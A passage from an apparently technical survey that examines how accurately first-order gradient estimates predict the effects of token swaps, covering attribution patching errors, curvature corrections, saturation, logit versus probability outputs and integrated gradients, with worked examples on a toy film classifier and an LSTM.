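*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compares the estimates with real swaps in attacks on dense retrievers. These search models turn a query and every passage in a collection into vectors, and return the passages whose vectors best match the query's. The attacker builds a passage by swapping one token at a time, so that it comes up for as many queries as possible. To estimate the effect of a swap, the attacker differentiates the passage's average similarity to a set of queries.

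One study of five retrievers published between 2020 and 2022 ranked possible replacement tokens by their gradient estimates and again by their real effects. The best replacement came first in the gradient's ranking 9% of the time and was in its first ten 58% of the time. (The study's wording could also mean that the gradient's first choice was among the ten best replacements 58% of the time.) The study's example of the size of the search assumes a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. With that many tokens, a random ranking would put the best one first 0.003% of the time and in the first ten 0.03% of the time, so the gradient did about 2,900 and 1,900 times better than chance.

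Choosing the gradient's top-ranked token without checking it would miss the best swap 91% of the time. Running the model on each of the top ten tokens would reduce that to 42%. Missing the best swap may not matter much if another token on the list is nearly as good, but ranks alone can't show whether one is, or whether the predicted effects were the right size.

Work on language models still tends to use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies how edits to a text change the internal activations of GPT-2. At each position it edits, it shortlists the 50 tokens with the largest estimated rise in loss and runs GPT-2 on each. For each swap it accepts, it also tries one random token at the same position as a control. If the chosen token does more damage than the random one, this is only weak evidence that the gradient finds damaging tokens, because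 the most damaging of 50 random tokens would probably also beat a single random token. A fairer control would run GPT-2 on the same number of random tokens and pick the most damaging one.

Exhaustive checks are easier for RNA, where each position has only four possible letters, and a later section describes one.

### Keeping the replacement close

A first-order estimate is most accurate near the point where we take the gradient, so one way to make the estimates better is to consider only nearby tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, used this idea to find glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model handles so badly that it can't even repeat them. Many of them were rare in the training data. GlitchMiner asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of its next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.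 The search then works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy for the current token, and the gradient of the entropy at that token's embedding.
2. Find the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, and estimate the entropy for each with the swap formula.
3. Run the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates, and continue from the one with the highest real entropy.

Wu and colleagues argue that AutoPrompt and later attack methods need large batches of exact runs because they apply the estimate to distant tokens, where it is unreliable. ARCA addresses the same problem by averaging gradients taken at several tokens instead of using the gradient at one.

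Across ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, on average, the first 1,000 tokens GlitchMiner proposed included 612 glitch tokens, and the first 2,000 included 980. These counts were 10.5% and 10.7% higher than those of earlier detectors.

We can't credit the gain to the limit of 32 neighbours, because the whole method differs from the earlier detectors, which looked for unusual patterns in the embeddings and didn't use the gradient of the entropy. One of those detectors relied on the observation that glitch tokens often lie close together, so searching near a glitch token could help even if the gradient estimates were worthless. Isolating the effect of the limit would require running the same search with and without it.

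Limiting the distance can also exclude the most important swaps. In the film classifier, the nearest word to "good" is "fine", so a search that considered only the nearest word would never try "bad", which has a much larger effect. And someone who wants to know the effect of replacing "good" with "bad" can't test a closer word instead.

### The size of the errors inside a network

The most detailed error measurements compare attribution patching with exact patching, so they concern hidden activations on pairs of prompts, not token embeddings. Hidden activations also have fewer layers between them and the output than token embeddings do.

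In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made this comparison for models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: naming the recipient of a gift, completing a fact, and continuing a text with a number larger than an earlier one. They made the second prompt by exchanging names in the first task and by replacing one token with a random one in the other two. The output was the log probability of the correct next token.

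The error for each task is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest real effects, divided by the range of the real effects. An error of 50% means the estimates were off by half that range on average. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the errors ran from 7% to 69%. For the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, they were 20% for names, 20% for numbers and 53% for facts.

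The estimates can still rank components fairly well even when their sizes are this far off. For facts in Gemma 2 2B, the error was 52%, but the rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. The film classifier's probability estimates were also in the right order but had the wrong sizes. But a badly underestimated component can drop down the ranking. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked only 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

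Most of the curvature behind these errors comes from the parts of the network after the neuron, rather than from the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the output with respect to a neuron was 2 to 66 times that of its activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction. A token swap changes the input to the first layer, so every layer can contribute curvature.

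Much closer to the output, first-order estimates can be very accurate. In one experiment in *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) replaced the vector that leaves the last block at the final position. Only the final normalisation and a linear step come after it, so this replacement has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt. In 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the first-order estimate's median error for each model was between 0.05% and 3.8% of the real effect on the log odds of two answers.

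These errors are for effects averaged over many prompt pairs, so errors for individual pairs may have cancelled. The estimates were less accurate for a fourteenth model, Gemma 2 9B, which limits its logits with a smooth nonlinear function. If one extra nonlinearity near the output can make the estimates worse, their accuracy on the other 13 models is little evidence that they would be accurate at token embeddings, which affect the output through the whole network.

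### Correcting for curvature

The remainder formula suggests a correction. We don't know the point ξ at which it needs the Hessian, but we can use the Hessian at the original text instead:

second-order estimate = g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H(x) Δ

The second-order estimate of a token swap's effect, which uses both the gradient and the Hessian, is exact if the Hessian is constant along the line between the two embeddings. Otherwise, the error is at most L|Δ|³/6, where Δ is the difference between the embeddings and L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along that line.

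A second approach is to take the gradient halfway between the two embeddings, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did with internal vectors. To see why this helps, let f(t) = F(x + tΔ) be the output after a fraction t of the swap. The real change is the average slope along the path:

F(x + Δ) − F(x) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt

The ordinary estimate uses the slope at the start, f′(0), for the whole path, while the midpoint estimate uses the slope halfway along, f′(½). If the slope changes at a constant rate, its value halfway equals its average, so the midpoint estimate is exact without computing second derivatives. Otherwise, its error comes from changes in the curvature and is approximately f‴/24, where f‴ is the third derivative along the path. The corresponding error for the second-order estimate is four times as large, f‴/6.

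We can test both corrections on the probability of "favourable" in the film classifier. At "good", its first derivative is 0.0707 and its second derivative is −0.272. For a swap to "bad", Δ is −2, so the second-order estimate is

−0.141 + ½ × (−0.272) × (−2)² = −0.686

The point halfway between "good" and "bad" is s = 0, where the slope is 1, so the midpoint estimate is 1 × (−2) = −2, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

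| Swap | First-order | Second-order | Midpoint | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" replaces "good" | −0.035 | −0.069 | −0.090 | −0.101 |
| "bad" replaces "good" | −0.141 | −0.686 | −2.000 | −0.964 |
| "bad" replaces "fine" | −0.630 | −2.069 | −1.180 | −0.863 |

Both corrections improve the estimate for the shortest swap. For the longest, the second-order estimate is better than the original but the midpoint estimate is worse. When "bad" replaces "fine", both corrections make the estimate worse, each predicting a fall of more than 1. According to the error formulas, the midpoint estimate is better only when the step is short enough for the later terms to be small.

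For long steps, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal parts and sum the second-order estimates for each part, which reduces the error bound by a factor of K². With five parts, the estimate for the swap from "good" to "bad" is −0.979, within 2% of the real change.

They tested the corrections on the attention heads from their comparison. These are some of the errors they found, again as a share of the range of real effects:

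| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order in five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The single correction more than doubled the error for Pythia 410M, much as it did when "bad" replaced "fine". In the other 13 combinations, it reduced the error by 4% to 92%. Zhang and Wang also quote reductions of 72–90% for attention heads, but only one of the 14 combinations in their main comparison reaches that range.

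The large errors for facts are hard to explain. If we divide the path into enough parts, the sum must converge to the real effect. Yet the error for Gemma 2 2B was still 40.7% with five parts, and 40.6% with a method that adds up ordinary gradients at ten points. The output might bend very abruptly somewhere along the path, which could explain the error. But two different methods gave almost the same error, so the estimates and the exact patches may have differed in some way unrelated to curvature.

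### Signs that an estimate is unreliable

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is the size of that term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |Δᵀ H Δ| / (2 |g · Δ|)

A score well below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is accurate. In Pythia 410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 selected 40% of all components and caught 89% of the components whose estimates had a relative error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check exactly than for deciding which are wrong.

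In the film classifier, the score is 0.96 for the swap from "good" to "fine" and 3.9 for the swap from "good" to "bad", and the warning is justified for both. The score is 2.3 for the swap from "fine" to "bad", but that estimate is off by only 27% of the real change. The curvature is high at "fine" but changes sign on the way to "bad", so much of its effect cancels.

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a different check on prompt pairs in both directions, comparing the midpoint estimate with one that averages the slopes at the two ends of the path. In theory, the midpoint estimate's error should be half as large as the averaged estimate's and have the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of the errors was −0.52, close to the predicted −0.5.

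Because the errors have this relationship, we can cancel most of them by adding twice the midpoint estimate to the estimate from the two ends and dividing by three. For the swap from "good" to "fine", the midpoint gives −0.090, the two ends give −0.123, and the combination gives −0.101, which is correct to three decimal places. For the swap from "good" to "bad", the combination gives −1.38, so it doesn't correct estimates over long distances.

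The combination is useful for testing the theory, but it doesn't save computation, because getting the slope at "fine" requires running the model on the edited review, and that run already gives us the real change.

The midpoint estimate also depends on how the model behaves at a vector that no text can produce. That behaviour may have little to do with either word, as when Llama 3 answered "green" for vectors between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas".

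### Learning the errors from a few exact runs

A different kind of correction uses some exact results to improve the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that the errors for different components on one prompt often have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
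2. Divide the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and measure a random sample from each group exactly.
3. Find the median error in the sample, and add it to the estimate for every component that has no exact measurement.
4. Spend the remaining budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

Guided-AP was tested on individual neurons in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, with 256 exact measurements per layer. The comparison method took exact measurements for the largest estimates, using the same running time, and made no correction. Guided-AP's average error was lower by 17–26% on Gemma, 11–24% on Qwen3 14B and 14–18% on Qwen3 32B.

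The sample used to calculate the correction has to be representative. The average error rose in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues used the components with the largest estimates, whose errors differed from those of the rest.

The correction doesn't always save time either. For Gemma, the fastest way to bring the total error down to 1% of the total real effect depended on the task. On naming a recipient, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while exact measurement of the largest estimates took 16.4. On matching a verb to its subject, 32 exact measurements were enough and took 0.43 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.25. On facts, Guided-AP missed the target, stopping at an error of 1.2%.

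Each attention head's average error can be learned on some prompts and used to correct the estimates on others. This correction reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75–79% for facts in Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but raised it by 52% for names in Qwen2.5 7B. Where the correction helped, it would take a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning it required.

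The same idea could apply to token swaps at one position. We could run the model on a sample of replacement tokens and add their median error to the estimates for the rest. But this wouldn't help a search choose among the untested tokens, because adding the same number to their estimates doesn't change their order. The errors may also vary too much in size for one correction to work. In the film classifier, the error for replacing "good" with "fine" is −0.066, while the error for "bad" has the same sign but is more than twelve times as large. Adding −0.066 to the estimate for "bad" gives −0.207, still far from the real −0.964.

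### When to run the swap instead

The table shows what further computation each method requires once we have run Llama 3 70B forwards and backwards on a text. It covers two cases, one known swap and all of the roughly 128,000 possible replacements at one position. A Hessian product is the Hessian multiplied by one vector, and we can compute it with a further backward pass.

| Method | One swap | Every replacement at one position |
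|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1 dot product | 128,000 dot products |
| Second-order | 1 Hessian product | 8,192 Hessian products |
| Midpoint | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 128,000 forward and 128,000 backward passes |
| Exact run | 1 forward pass | 128,000 forward passes |

For one known swap, the exact run is the best choice. Both corrections give a less reliable answer and need a backward pass, which usually takes more computation than the exact run's forward pass. The midpoint estimate can never take less computation than the exact run, because it needs a forward pass at the halfway vector before its backward pass. It also needs a new midpoint for every replacement, so it loses the main advantage of the swap formula, which gets all its estimates from one gradient.

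For their second-order correction for attention heads, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for each head on each prompt, while an exact patch needs one forward pass. By this count, the correction takes no less compute than measuring each head's effect exactly. They do show, though, that it takes much less compute than adding up gradients at many points, which they estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

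The second-order correction could save computation when we want to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at one position. The 8,192 Hessian products would give us the whole Hessian for that embedding, and we could then compute each token's correction by ordinary matrix multiplication. Even if each product took as much computation as four forward passes, the total would be about 33,000 forward passes, compared with 128,000 to run every replacement exactly. The second-order estimates for distant tokens could still be worse than the first-order ones, as with the film classifier.

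A search needs far fewer forward passes if it uses first-order estimates to make a shortlist and then tests only those swaps exactly. Testing the 100 tokens with the best estimates at each of ten positions takes 1,000 forward passes, whereas testing every swap takes 1.28 million. In models that read from left to right, each exact test can also reuse the stored results for the tokens before the swap, because a later token doesn't affect them. The result from Su and colleagues suggests that even a good shortlist will often miss the best token, so it is worth also testing some random tokens outside the list, as Kramár and colleagues did with activations.

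## Saturation, or small gradients at words that matter

If the embedding gradient at a word is nearly zero, so is every entry of the one-hot gradient there, and the swap formula predicts that no replacement will have much effect. This prediction can be badly wrong. In the film classifier, setting the embedding of "good" to zero lowers the probability of "favourable" from 0.982 to 0.5, a fall of 0.482. Gradient × input predicts a fall of only 0.071, because the curve is nearly flat at "good" and steep further down.

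Saturation occurs when the output is flat around an input, so a feature that matters has a gradient near zero. It is an extreme form of the curvature error described earlier, and it can ruin the ranking of words as well as the estimated sizes of their effects. An unimportant word with a slightly larger gradient will rank above an important word whose gradient is nearly zero.

### Where the complaint came from

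Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) raised the problem for individual units inside a network in *Not Just A Black Box*. A ReLU has a slope of zero when it is off, but being off can carry information. In their example, which treats 0 as the neutral value for each input, a small network outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0. When both inputs are −1, a ReLU switches off and the output is 0.1. The change in the inputs caused that drop, but both gradients at (−1, −1) are zero.

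They made the same point about LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Gates control how much of the memory passes on, and each gate's setting comes from a sigmoid or a similar curve. When a gate is almost fully open or closed, the curve's slope is near zero, even if the gate's setting matters a lot to the output.

They also trained a network to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contain both the pattern GATA and the pattern CAGATG. On the sequence they show, gradient × input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a neutral input, found both patterns. They took the gradient before the final sigmoid, so the sigmoid can't have shrunk it. If the network had learned the rule, removing GATA would have changed its output, but they don't report testing this. A single sequence also doesn't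 show how often gradient × input misses a pattern.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), the first paper on integrated gradients, argued that whole networks have the same problem. Its first example was a photograph that Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the label didn't depend on them.

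### Scaling the input up from zero

To find out how common saturation was, Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random images and multiplied every pixel by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class flattened in every case, usually by about α = 0.2, even when the final probability was well below 1. The scores before the softmax and the activations in the middle of the network also flattened.

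*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured how early the logit flattens, using 2,500 images. On average, the logit completed 90% of its rise by α = 0.28 in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. In an example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023), the logit makes nearly all of its rise, from 0 to 7.2, by α = 0.2.

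For images, some of this flatness may just mean that the network can recognise objects in poor light. Sundararajan and colleagues call this robustness natural and suppose that the training set contained some dark images. Words have no equivalent of brightness, so their experiment on text is more relevant here.

For that experiment, they used an LSTM language model and 20 random passages from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They multiplied the embeddings of the first 10 words of each passage by α and recorded the probability of the next word. All but one of the probability curves started near zero, fluctuated, and flattened near α = 1. The exception was already above zero at α = 0, and the "word" to predict there was the marker for words outside the vocabulary.

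Not every network saturates this much. Sundararajan and colleagues also tested a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Its inputs include one-hot vectors for atom types, which are discrete, like text. Its curves were flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1.

A flat scaling curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the inputs change together. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve at α = 1 is

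dF/dα = Σ_i g_i · x_i

The slope of the curve is the sum of the gradient × input scores over all positions. Where the curve is flat, the scores add up to about zero, but large positive and negative scores could be cancelling. Miglani and colleagues found that the length of the gradient stayed well above zero where the logit hardly changed.

The same experiment would be hard to interpret for a transformer, because normalisation largely undoes changes in a vector's size. In BERT, the curve would be flat for all but very small values of α, whether or not the model was saturated. Reducing α doesn't fade the words out evenly in Llama either. *GrAInS* (2025), which describes a method for steering large language models, repeats the warning that plain gradients can saturate, but the scaling curves above come from image classifiers, a molecule network and an LSTM.

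### "More" and "than"

One of the LSTM's predictions shows what saturation can do to an explanation. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. Sundararajan and colleagues list these gradient scores for the four preceding words:

| Word | Gradient score |
|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.0054 |
| more | −0.0009 |

"Claimed" has the highest score and "more" has a slightly negative one, although we would expect "more" to score highest because "than" often follows it. The paper doesn't specify how each gradient was reduced to one number. The four scores add up to 0.0031. If they are gradient × input, scaling up all four embeddings by 1% would raise the probability by only about 0.00003, which would match the flat ends of the scaling curves.

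They attribute the small scores to saturation, which is plausible. But they judge the score for "more" by what we know about English, and they don't report the model's prediction with "more" removed. Without that prediction, we can't tell whether the gradient was a poor estimate of the effect of removing the word.

### Strong, redundant and jointly necessary words

Three small functions show why the removal has to be checked. In each, a and b each measure how much evidence one word provides, and removing a word sets its value to zero.

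- One strong word: the output is min(1, a) with a = 2. "Superb" provides twice the evidence the classifier needs, and any evidence above 1 has no further effect.
- Two redundant words: the output is min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1. A review calls a film "good" and "enjoyable", and either word would be enough.
- Two words needed together: the output is max(0, a + b − 1) with a = b = 1. "Not bad" is favourable only if both words are there.

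| Case | Gradient × input for each word | Effect of removing one word | Effect of removing all the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong word | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two redundant words | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two words needed together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient misjudges the removal of a single word only when one strong word is past the threshold. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a), to argue that gradients are unsuitable for explaining predictions. Even in this saturated case, the gradient is right about some edits. If "superb" is replaced with a word for which a = 1.5, the predicted and real effects are both zero. The estimate is wrong only if the new word takes a below 1.

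When two words are redundant, the output stays at 1 if either one remains, so a gradient of zero correctly predicts the effect of removing either word alone. But the gradient does not show that removing both would lower the output to 0.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the redundant case to criticise both removal experiments and gradients, since both give each word a score of zero. The criticism is fair if the scores are meant to divide credit for the prediction, because the two words together produced it. But both methods give the right answer about what happens when "enjoyable" alone is removed.

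Redundancy is probably common in long texts. A 300-word review may contain a dozen favourable words, none of which makes much difference by itself. To detect redundant pairs, we would have to remove two words at a time, and 300 words form 44,850 pairs. Removing runs of neighbouring words, as Poerner and colleagues do, takes far fewer tests but misses redundant words that are far apart.

When two words are needed together, nothing is saturated, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either one. But the two effects add up to 2, while the output is only 1. Sundararajan and colleagues made the general point in 2016 that removing features one at a time can give scores whose total is too small or too large, depending on how the features combine. The exact match between gradient and removal also depends on the values of a and b. With a = b = 0.8, the output is 0.6 and gradient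 × input predicts a fall of 0.8 for each word, but the output can fall only to 0.

These functions also show a limit of the scaling experiment. If we multiply all the inputs by α, the output is min(1, 2α) both for one strong word and for two redundant words, so we can't tell from a curve that flattens near α = 1 whether removing one word would matter. To find out for "than", we would need to run the LSTM with "more" replaced by a zero vector or another word.

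### Using the logit instead of the probability

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues recommended scoring inputs by their effect on the value before the final softmax or sigmoid. The benefit is easiest to calculate for the log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class or token we want to explain. In the film classifier, the log-odds and the logit are the same. For any number of classes,

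∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × ∂L/∂x

∂(ln p)/∂x = (1 − p) × ∂L/∂x

As p approaches 1, both multipliers approach zero, even if the log-odds are still changing steeply. For "good" in the film classifier, they have these effects:

| Output | Gradient × input | Real fall when the embedding is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| Log probability | 0.072 | 0.675 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 4 |

The log-odds can also show differences in confidence that barely change the other outputs. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a probability rising from 99% to 99.9999%, which raises the log probability by only 0.01 but the log-odds by about 9.2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) similarly warns that the log probability stops rising meaningfully once the correct answer is the model's top guess.

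But changing the output to log-odds can't change how the words in a text rank by gradient. For a single prediction, p(1 − p) is one number that multiplies every word's gradient, so the three outputs give gradients of different sizes but the same ranking. If "claimed" ranks above "more" for the probability of "than", it also does for the log-odds.

The final softmax also doesn't explain why the score for "more" was so small. At p = 0.5307, its multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.249, almost the maximum of 0.25. On the log-odds scale, the score of −0.0009 becomes about −0.0036, still tiny. The flatness must come from earlier in the network, and the LSTM's gates are an obvious candidate.

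The multiplier matters more in the second example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the model gave the correct next word, the company name "ual", a probability of only 0.0062. The best clue is the earlier mention of "ual" in the sentence, but its gradient score was only 0.000047. Dividing by p(1 − p) raises the score to about 0.0077, which still ranks fourth by size, behind "after", "halt" and "news".

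When there are more than two classes, the raw logit is not the same as the log-odds, and its gradient can mislead because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose the film classifier had a logit of 4s + 10s for "favourable" and 10s for "unfavourable". Its probabilities would be the same as before, but the gradient of the "favourable" logit would be 14 instead of 4. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could produce models with identical probabilities and very different logit gradients. A word that raises every logit equally would have a large logit gradient but no effect on any prediction.

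This common shift cancels in the log-odds and in the difference between two logits. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) removes it by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from the target's logit, and reports that GPT-2's raw target logits are around −100.

The choice between a logit and a log probability can change the ranking of words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.57 between the scores for prompt tokens under these two outputs, and 0.47 between the scores under the log probability and the probability. The scores presumably combine several gradients, because with a single gradient the log probability and probability scores would be positive multiples of each other and would rank the tokens identically.

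Which output is best also depends on what we want to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example sigmoid(a + b) with a = b = 100. Removing either input leaves the probability practically at 1 but lowers the logit from 200 to 100, so the inputs are redundant only for the probability. Lerma and Lucas prefer the probability in general, because training compares it with the correct answer, but they accept the logit for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. If we want to know whether an edit would change the model's answer, the logit has the advantage of showing how much evidence is left after the edit.

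Every word's gradient is zero if we differentiate the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after a change to an embedding. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so we might use it to find the words that most affect the whole list of next-word probabilities. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jacobian Scopes* why this gives zero. The divergence can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the original text is always at a minimum, where the slope is zero. They instead use the divergence's second derivatives to find the internal direction to which the predictions are most sensitive, then differentiate the model's final internal vector along that direction. This takes one backward pass, and the result isn't automatically zero.

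These outputs don't help if the network flattens before its last step. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits can't vanish, but notes that guaranteeing this for gradients further back would require another assumption. The paper is about gradients with respect to the weights, but the same reasoning applies to embeddings. Inception's logits flattened along with its probabilities, and an attention weight close to 0 or 1 can block the gradient in any layer of a transformer.

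If the logit itself is min(1, a) and a = 2, its gradient and all its higher derivatives are zero. Near that point, it equals a function that is always 1 and does not depend on the word. We cannot distinguish these two functions by any calculation at the original text alone, so we have to evaluate the model at another input, such as the text without the word.

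## What integrated gradients repair, and what they do not

When a model's output is flat around a text, the gradient at that text can't show which words produced the output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2016, also use gradients at other inputs. These inputs lie on a straight line between a baseline, such as the same text with every embedding set to zero, and the real text.

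### Adding up gradients along a line

Let x be all the embeddings of the text and x′ those of the baseline. A fraction α of the way along the line, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The score for coordinate k of the embedding at position i is

IG_ik = (x_ik − x′_ik) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_ik dα

A token's score is the sum of the scores for its coordinates, which we can write as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ḡ_i

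where ḡ_i is the average embedding gradient at position i along the line. With a baseline of zero vectors, this is gradient × input with the average gradient in place of the gradient at the text.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_(j=1)^m g_i(j/m)

Here g_i(α) is the embedding gradient at position i when the input is a fraction α of the way along the line. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, and Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 as the usual number of points.

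For a review that ends in "good", the slope of the film classifier's probability of "favourable" falls from 1 at the baseline, s = 0, to 0.071 at "good". Approximating the integral with five points gives a score of 0.388, and 50 points give 0.473, while the exact value is 0.482. Much of the error comes from taking the gradient at the end of each step, since five gradients taken at the midpoints give 0.482.

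### Why the scores add up

The exact score of 0.482 is also the difference between the probability for "good", 0.982, and the probability at the baseline, 0.5. To see why, let f(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

f′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · g_i(α)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

F(x) − F(x′) = Σ_i IG_i

This is the completeness property from the first section. The proof also covers networks with ReLUs, as long as the line meets their kinks at only finitely many points.

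Completeness lets us check the numerical sum, because we can compute the left-hand side with two forward passes. In the film example, the five-point sum falls short by about a fifth, so it needs more points. The check is especially useful for models like BERT, where most of the change in the normalised vector happens in the last 1% of the path as the summed input vector shrinks to zero. The first of 50 evenly spaced points is at α = 0.02, so the sum would miss most of that change.

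In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that if an input differs from its baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradient × input violates this axiom. If the output is min(1, a) and the word "superb" has a = 2, the gradient is zero, so "superb" gets a score of zero.

Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because of completeness. Every feature that is the same in both inputs has x_i − x′_i = 0 and scores zero, so the feature that differs gets the whole change in output. For "superb", the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. Walker and colleagues give a score of 2 for the same function, which can't be right because the output rises by only 1.

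### "More" gets most of the credit

For the LSTM that predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more", Sundararajan and colleagues report these scores:

| Word | Gradient score | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 | −0.1814 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 | −0.1363 |
| claimed | 0.0054 | 0.1890 |
| more | −0.0009 | 0.6609 |
| Total | 0.0031 | 0.5322 |

"More" now has by far the highest score, as we would expect. In the example where the model predicted the company name "ual", the earlier mention of "ual" rises from fourth place to first, with about two thirds of the total.

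The scores for "than" add up to slightly more than the predicted probability, 0.5307. They should add up to that probability minus the probability at the baseline. Since the baseline probability can't be negative, the total is at least 0.0015 too high. This error is small compared with the scores.

The score of 0.6609 is the share of the total credited to "more" when all four embeddings grow from zero together. It can't be the effect of removing "more", because a probability of 0.5307 can't fall by 0.6609. "The" and "shareholders" have negative shares, so the other two words' scores add up to more than the total. As with the gradient scores, we judge the new scores by how well they fit what we know about English, and they look better because they fit.

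Images provide some further evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with plain gradients on 100 photographs, measuring the share of each method's total score that fell inside boxes people had drawn around the objects. Integrated gradients had the larger share on 82 of them. They caution that the surroundings can also contribute to a prediction, so the method with the larger share isn't always more accurate.

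### Sharing credit between words

The three small functions from the previous section show when an integrated score equals the effect of removing a word. The baseline is zero for every word.

| Case | Gradient × input for each word | Integrated gradients for each word | Effect of removing one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong word | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two redundant words | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Two words needed together | 1 | ½ | 1 |

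Only the score for the strong word equals the removal effect. When the two words are redundant, the output rises during the first half of the path and then stays flat. When both words are needed together, the output stays flat during the first half and then rises. In both cases, each word has a slope of 1 for half the path, so it gets half the credit.

Splitting the credit equally is sensible, since the two words play the same role. But a reader who sees ½ and ½ can't tell whether the output would stay the same if one word were removed. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual features cannot represent such interactions.

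Integrated gradients can give a word a score of zero even when removing it would reduce the output to zero. Suppose the output is min(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 3, so both words are needed but b is stronger than necessary. Along the line from zero, a is always smaller than b, so the output depends only on a. The integrated scores are therefore 1 for a and 0 for b, yet removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0.

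Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare integrated gradients with Shapley–Shubik, a rule from economics that adds the features one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average change it makes. Here the output rises only when the second word is added, so each word gets ½. The researchers call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

The axioms don't settle the choice of path either. Any smooth path from the baseline to the text gives scores with the same total, but different paths can divide that total differently among the features. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but Shapley–Shubik, which averages over many paths, does too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that all the proofs of integrated gradients' uniqueness fix the class of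 methods and the path in advance.

The score also depends on the baseline. For "good" in the film classifier, it is 0.482 when the baseline is s = 0 and 0.964 when the baseline is "bad".

### A path between two real texts

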